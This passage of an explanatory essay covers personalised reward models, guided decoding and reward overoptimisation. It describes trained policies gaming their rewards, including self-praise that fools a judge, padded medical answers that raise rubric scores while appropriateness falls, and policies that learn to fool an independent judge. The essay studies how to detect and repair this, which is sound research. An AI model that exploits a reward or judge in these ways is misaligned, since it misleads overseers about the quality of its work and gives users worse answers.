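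Training a separate policy for every user would cost too much, so Rezk and colleagues used the rewards for reward-guided decoding, which leaves the policy's weights alone and intervenes as it writes. At each step, the method takes the policy's most likely next tokens and picks the token $v$ with the highest value of

$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(x, y_{<t}, v)$$

The first term favours fluent text, the second favours the user's taste, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Suppose the support assistant has written "Hold the reset button for ten seconds". It can stop there or add a comma and go on to the warning. With invented scores:

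| Next token | Log-probability | Reward | Total, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Total, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | −0.5 | 0.2 | **−0.40** | −0.3 |
| Comma | −1.2 | 1.1 | −0.65 | **−0.1** |

With the larger $\lambda$, the assistant continues. But the reward model has to predict whether an unfinished sentence could lead to a good response, and most reward models are trained only on finished responses.

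Rezk and colleagues therefore checked whether the combined score still ranked a user's preferred response above the rejected one. On TLDR, a set of summaries with simple differences in style, LoRE's combined score was right 81% of the time, compared with 62% to 65% for the policy's probabilities alone. MPU's reward model alone was right 77% of the time, but its combined score was right only 50% to 55% of the time. On PRISM, which records real people's conversations with chatbots, a single reward model for everyone (77.9%) beat every personalised one. New users in PRISM supplied only about 15 pairs each, which may be too few to personalise a model well.

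### Comparing the output with what users wrote

The third dataset, Pref-LaMP, is the paper's own and consists of researchers' abstracts with their original titles. Each method writes a title for an abstract, and the test compares it with the real one. The main measure is ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. If the real title is "A Simple Method for Ranking Answers", then "A Simple Method for Sorting Replies" shares four of its six words and scores 67 out of 100.

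The policies were Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The retrieved examples were earlier abstracts and titles by the same author, chosen for their similarity to the new abstract.

| ROUGE-1 | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, no reward | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Best reward-guided method | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 46.0 |
| Random examples | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

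The rewards did better with the two smaller policies and the examples did better with the two larger ones, which would make sense if larger models learn more from their prompts. For the 7B model, the examples' lead over the best reward method is 3 to 5 points in the paper's abstract but 2.9 in the full results. Each prompt contains only a few examples, but they were drawn from about 49 titles per new user, so the method isn't suited to someone with only a handful of titles.

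Examples don't always help. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) found that randomly chosen examples cut ROUGE-1 from 44.3 to 16.2 on the title task that Pref-LaMP comes from, although a judge's average score rose slightly. Such a large drop suggests that the output changed in length or format, not just in style.

The accuracy of the reward model made almost no difference to the titles. These are results with the 7B policy.

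| Reward model | Accuracy on preference pairs | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all users | 85.0% | 45.96 |
| MPU-Avg, a variant of MPU | 67.3% | 45.92 |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 45.97 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.82 |

PReF's reward was barely more accurate than chance, but it produced most of the same small gain over the plain prompt. The gain therefore probably has little to do with knowing the user.

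The way Rezk and colleagues built the pairs may explain part of this. The rejected title in each pair is the real title of a similar paper by someone else, so a reward model can often reject it because it doesn't fit the abstract, without learning anything about the author's style. That would also explain why the model for all users was so accurate. When the policy writes a title, every candidate already fits the abstract, so checking for fit is of little use.

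Guided decoding adds another problem, because a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce better text. A second version of the shared reward model, which averages its scores over all the tokens, had the most accurate combined score of the reward-guided methods (78%) but a ROUGE-1 of only 38.9. Rezk and colleagues suggest that a score can be right on average over a finished text and still favour one bad token, which then makes the rest of the text go wrong.

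### How to win 100% of the time

Researchers often evaluate a personalised policy by using its own reward model to compare the new output with the old. Several of these methods do very well on that test. With the 7B policy, GenARM, a reward model designed to score individual tokens, rated the titles it guided above those from the plain prompt 99.8% of the time, but their ROUGE-1 score was slightly lower (45.2 versus 45.5). The shared reward model had a 99.9% win rate by its own scores, but improved ROUGE-1 by only half a point.

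The test is circular, because guided decoding picks tokens for their high reward and the evaluation then counts how often the reward is higher. Guided decoding would also win nearly every time if the reward simply counted exclamation marks. A high win rate shows that the decoding method increases the reward, but not that the user would prefer the result. Across the methods, neither this win rate nor either kind of accuracy predicted ROUGE-1, though only about ten methods were compared.

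### How far the result goes

Rezk and colleagues recommend retrieved examples for models of 3 billion parameters or more. Their evidence comes from one task with single-line outputs, and it relies heavily on measures of word overlap. *Panza* (2024), a study of personalised email writing, found that such measures capture paraphrasing but can't distinguish one person's style from another's. In Rezk and colleagues' study, a measure that compares meaning also favoured the examples. The reward models had just half a billion parameters, and the study used them only to guide decoding. Rezk and colleagues did not train a policy on them with GRPO, and they ruled out best-of-N sampling as too slow.

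Two later papers tested best-of-N and added the reward to the examples instead of pitting one against the other. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, put retrieved examples of the user's writing in the policy's prompt, sampled up to 30 candidates and had a reward model choose. They estimate the quality of the chosen candidate as

$$U(N) \approx \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,c\sqrt{\ln N}$$

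where $\mu$ is the candidates' average quality, $\sigma$ their spread, $c$ a constant and $\rho$ the correlation between the reward and true quality. If $\rho$ is zero, extra candidates are wasted, and if it is negative, they do harm. On the same title task, a reward model trained on all users together chose no better than chance, because it ranked the candidates in the wrong direction for 46% of the abstracts.

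A better reward model did help. Zhang and He trained one per user that predicts both a score and its own uncertainty, so examples it can't predict influence its training less. With 30 candidates, it closed 51% to 84% of the gap between a random choice and the best possible one, depending on the task. However, the users were the ones with the longest histories, and short titles left less room for improvement than reviews or abstracts. A prompted judge given a description of the user did about as well as random guessing.

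Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, found much the same on nine datasets. The policy's prompt already contained the user's history, and the best of 64 candidates was much closer to the user's real text than a typical one. When general-purpose reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters picked the candidate, they achieved at most 23% of that improvement. A network with 2.8 million parameters, which takes the policy's hidden states as input, picked better than all of them on every dataset. It was trained on other candidates, scored by their overlap with what users had written. An 8-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on the same data did better still.

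Probably no selector can achieve the full improvement, because the best candidate is the one that shares the most words with a text the selector doesn't have, and some of that overlap is luck. Both papers also use word overlap as their main measure, a weakness they share with Pref-LaMP. But they show that a reward can still help when the prompt contains examples, if it is trained on the kind of choice it will be used to make. When Ma and colleagues used their network to guide decoding instead, it usually did only about as well as choosing from one to four candidates, which supports Rezk and colleagues' doubts about that method.

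### When a reward is still needed

Examples in a prompt only work while the prompt is there, so if the router company gives its model to resellers who write their own prompts, the behaviour has to be in the weights. That requires training, though not necessarily a separate reward model. Askell and colleagues used a method they called context distillation, which trains a model without the prompt to match the probabilities the same model produces with it. People preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time.

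This kind of training has a reward hidden inside it. When a policy maximises a reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is the starting one with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) assumes that a model with a demonstration $c$ in its prompt approximates that best policy. Solving for the reward then gives, apart from a constant,

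$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x, c)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

This has the same form as DPO's implicit reward. If the examples raise the probability of an answer with the warning from 0.05 to 0.20, that answer's reward is $\beta \ln 4$, or about $1.39\beta$. An answer that the examples make less likely gets a negative reward. Some recent methods add an ordinary task reward to this signal, according to *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026).

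A separate reward is more useful when nobody can write a good example. The company's staff may be able to tell which of two diagnoses of an intermittent fault is better without being able to produce either. They can then label preference pairs but can't write good examples for a prompt. Askell and colleagues found that when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries, models trained to rank responses did much better than models trained to imitate good ones. The difference was small on tasks with only right and wrong answers.

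The company may also want answers better than its examples. Askell and colleagues warned that a prompt may only teach a model to imitate what it has already seen. An assistant that copies the staff's answers will also copy their usual omissions, whereas a reward can favor the rare drafts that avoid them and make those drafts more common.

However, the reward has to contain something that the examples don't. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) learns a reward by training a classifier to distinguish expert demonstrations from the policy's own responses. This improved models that had already been fine-tuned on demonstrations, but the classifier gives its highest scores to the responses that look most like the expert's. To do better than the expert, the policy needs a reward based on something else, such as customers' choices between answers or a check on whether the router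 works afterwards.

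## How does each fail when a model is trained hard against it?

A reward based on customers' choices lets a policy improve on the staff's own answers, but it also exposes the policy to the reward's mistakes. Training finds and reinforces responses with high scores, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward overrates them.

Suppose the true quality $q$ of the company's draft answers and the reward's errors both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and have nothing to do with each other. Among drafts that score $s$ points above average, the average gain in quality is

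$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(\text{error})} = \frac{s}{2}$$

A draft that scores 2 points above average is typically 1 point better, and one that scores 4 above is typically 2 points better. The overestimate grows, but the highest-scoring draft is still the best choice. Quality falls only if the reward's errors get worse as the policy moves away from responses the reward scores accurately. For example, if longer answers usually won in the labelled pairs, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when they are already far too long.

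### The curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured what happens when a policy is trained hard against a fine-tuned reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's responses.

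One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy reward model chose "A sponge" as the best of ten answers, but a sentence about tornadoes as the best of a hundred. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gain for best-of-N sampling and for reinforcement learning:

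$$R_{\text{bon}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how fast quality improves early on, and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that improvement. For best-of-N, the slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$ reaches zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.16$, the gain peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2.5$. The divergence for best-of-N is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, so each $d$ corresponds to a number of drafts $N$.

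| Drafts per prompt | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.93 |

On this curve, picking the best of four drafts is far from the peak, and even picking the best of 60,000 does little damage. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

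Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from the starting model, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Its curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the gain reaches 1.6 at $d = 5.3$ and is back to zero at $d = 14.4$. Beyond that, the policy is worse than the model it started from. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and didn't improve the score at a given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

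With fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but collecting four times as many did. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* connects the number of comparisons $M$ to how far a policy can safely move. Under its assumptions, no method that learns only from those comparisons can gain more than roughly

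$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $\sigma$ is the spread in quality and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. If $p$ is 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises it from 9.2 to 11.5, and raises the maximum gain by only 12%. The experiments behind this law selected or reweighted finished responses and did not train a policy.

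DPO can be overoptimised even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not eliminate the overoptimisation.

The 2022 curves leave out the error that comes from differences between the gold model's ratings and people's. The proxy chose an answer about potholes from 30,000 drafts for the riddle, and the gold model rated it above the sponge answer.

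### Rubric scores follow the same pattern

Prompted rewards can also rise while quality falls. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy on HealthBench-Hard, a set of medical prompts with physician-written criteria. The policy's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the score from Claude fell more than 21 points from its peak.

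The policy was probably learning to get high scores from GPT-4o-mini in particular, because one curve rose while the other fell. A judge that is always too generous would raise every score by the same amount, so it couldn't cause the curves to move in opposite directions.

Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every response to a prompt, so the policy cannot rely on any one criterion. In the science run, when half the criteria were dropped, the fall was 16.4 points instead of 21.5. The peaks were about the same with or without dropout, so the method reduces overoptimisation but does not prevent it.

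### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

A rubric reward can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric is missing one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates these failures by regrading responses with a panel of three frontier judges. If the training judge has just begun to credit a criterion and all three panel judges find that the response doesn't meet it, the paper counts the credit as wrong.

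With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the share of new credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. For the criterion "Warns that the reset erases the Wi-Fi name and password", a judge might accept an answer that mentions only the name, one that merely implies the loss by telling the customer to set up the network again, or one that says vaguely that settings may change. Each kind accounted for about a third of the wrong credits.

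A better judge didn't make up for gaps in the rubric. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect judges and verifiers, reports a test in which strong judges compared whole answers without seeing the rubric. On 78.4% of prompts, they preferred the starting model to the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including something, and rarely penalised them for including what they should have left out.

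### Higher scores, worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found an even larger split. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on the detailed criteria for each case, the kind of score that training raises. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training did not use, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

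Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in a long answer.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both measures. It agreed with physicians' verdicts almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Two judges that compared answers without a rubric also chose the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided.

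In the earlier test of edited answers, naming one more medical item raised the reward far more than including the most important advice did, which suggested a cause. The paper checked this by changing one part of the training at a time.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
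| The same, with a strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| The same criteria in groups, all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| The same criteria, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers were no more appropriate, so length alone wasn't the cause. The KL penalty preserved appropriateness mainly because it kept the policy from learning much. Changing how the criteria were combined helped without reducing coverage.

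Protocol-level rubrics, the paper's own method, start from the all-or-nothing groups described earlier. Before training, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. Each description ends with a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care. An answer that meets this condition gets no credit for that group, whatever else it contains.

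Grouping reduces the reward for isolated facts. Suppose a group of three criteria carries 40% of the weight and earns it only if all three are met. If an answer meets two of them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and the verdicts are independent, meeting the third adds 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.07 to the expected reward. If the 0.2 rises to 0.9, meeting the third adds 0.32, so the policy gains most by completing a group it has nearly finished.

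The method recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, which still left the policy well below the untrained model. Credit still adds up across groups, so including extra material still earns more reward. In medicine, asking the judge for one overall grade on the original checklist did just as well, and it doesn't require rewriting the checklist. Fine-tuning on good example answers did better than any of these rewards, with an appropriateness score of 66.3 and about the same coverage as protocol-level rubrics. However, it lowered accuracy on a separate set of medical exam questions.

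The damage varied by domain. To compare domains, the paper scored answers to 200 prompts in each on whether they dealt with the main request first, suited the user, left out useless material and were clear about uncertainty.

| Domain | Starting model | Change with weighted sum | Change with protocol-level rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
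| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In medicine, naming an item earned about a third as much credit as adding real content. In science, naming earned nothing, but the policy could still earn credit for correct but unrequested material. It is debatable whether this made the science answers worse. In comparisons of whole answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always chose the trained policy's, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 90% of the pairs it decided. The paper doesn't explain why writing improved.

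In a repeated medical run, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. A company that tests only the final policy would find the damage long after most of it had happened. Companies also need a measure outside the rubric, because the share of rubric criteria met can rise while answers get worse. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with a statistical estimate of quality and gains 1.7 points, but that gain is in the share of rubric criteria met.

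### Adding criteria during training

Nobody can list every bad habit a policy might develop. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore add criteria as training proceeds. Their method, OnlineRubrics, works in four steps for each prompt:

1. The current policy and an earlier version of it each write eight answers.
2. A language model compares the answers in pairs and looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
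3. It turns the useful differences into weighted criteria and removes duplicates, which leaves about eight.
4. A judge scores the current answers on the original and new criteria together, and the policy updates.

A policy may learn to praise its own answers. For example, it may write "The following advice is the most relevant", and the judge may then mark the advice as relevant. If the support assistant began calling its own instructions "the safest method", a comparison with its older answers could reveal the change and lead to a criterion against unsupported claims.

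They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with several rewards and the same training method. The table shows win rates on two chat benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval | With length control | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the initial policy | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
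| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

OnlineRubrics beat the fixed human-written rubrics by more than 8 points on AlpacaEval and by about 2 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. When AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for response length, its lead shrinks to between 2.4 and 3.5 points and the fixed rubrics show no improvement over the starting model, so much of the apparent progress probably came from longer responses.

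Writing criteria from one answer at a time, without a comparison, raised the AlpacaEval score only to 48.1. But the method depends on the language model that writes the criteria. If that model is also biased toward self-praise, its criteria may reward it. Rezaei and colleagues report final benchmark scores, which don't show whether the new criteria delayed or reduced a later fall in quality.

### Finding and repairing each failure

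These failures need different tests and repairs.

| Source of the error | Example for the router company | How to find it | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accidental pattern in a reward model's training pairs | Longer answers keep scoring higher | Have staff label the policy's latest answers and compare the labels with the scores | Label pairs that break the pattern, then retrain |
| A criterion missing from the rubric | Every answer gains ten correct but useless tips | Have people compare new and old answers without the rubric | Add a criterion, or change how criteria combine |
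| A bias in the judge | Calling a method "the safest" earns credit for safety | Regrade the answers with a judge from another developer | Reword the criterion or replace the judge |

The three can occur together. A prompted judge can have the length bias too, as GPT-4o did in PreferenceHack. A reward model trained on a judge's labels can learn both the judge's biases and any accidental patterns in the pairs.

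Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh labels between $k$ rounds of training that together cover the same total distance $d$. If each new reward model is as good as the first and the distances add up, the final gain increases by $\beta d \ln k$. On the illustrative curve above, four rounds would add 0.3 × 5.3 × ln 4 = 2.2 to a gain of 1.6. This estimate is optimistic, and the formula must fail for large $k$, but it shows why fresh labels can help more than better early stopping.

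Editing a rubric is much faster. In the medical experiment, adding one criterion to every checklist raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 without reducing coverage. The criterion required the answer to address the question, stay within scope and suit the person. This closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check, so the gain shows that a known omission is easy to repair, not that developers will notice it. The training judge also applied the criterion badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failures the judge had recorded on the untrained model's answers and found about half of them unjustified.

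Bias in the judge is the hardest failure to fix by editing the specification, because the same judge has to interpret the new wording. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length as typical exploits, and studies how policies find biases deliberately added to judges. Regrading with another judge helps only if the two don't share a weakness. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which policies trained with reasoning judges also learned to fool an independent judge, and won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons.

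One warning sign doesn't require a second judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* has the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measures how much less probability the same policy assigns to those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's requirements. With a weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising.

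### Do readable criteria resist exploitation?

Readable criteria make failures easier to diagnose. Researchers could sort tens of thousands of incorrectly awarded credits by cause because each one was tied to a particular criterion.

Being able to read a rubric's criteria doesn't make the rubric harder to exploit. A criterion such as "is well organised" may appear in thousands of rubrics, so a policy that finds an easy way to satisfy it gains reward on every prompt that uses it. In the medical experiment, the same checklist did less damage when the judge read it as a whole and gave one grade than when it gave separate credit for each criterion, although the developers could read the criteria equally well in both cases.

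Some results favour rubrics as training rewards. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiment, training on fixed human-written rubrics produced a slightly better policy than training on a judge's overall score, but both rewards came from prompted judges, and the judges were different. *Checking the Checkers* cites a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but produced better policies when used for training. A better final policy may only mean that training stopped before the reward's faults mattered.

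None of these studies compares a scalar reward model with a rubric under equal optimisation. Weng et al. and Jia et al. trained the same policy with each kind of reward, but compared only the finished policies. A direct test would train one policy both ways with the same prompts and algorithm, save it at regular intervals, and have people grade the answers without knowing which reward produced them. It would then compare how high quality peaks and how far it falls afterwards, at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Comparing at equal numbers of steps could mislead, because a reward that moves the policy more slowly would look safer than it is.
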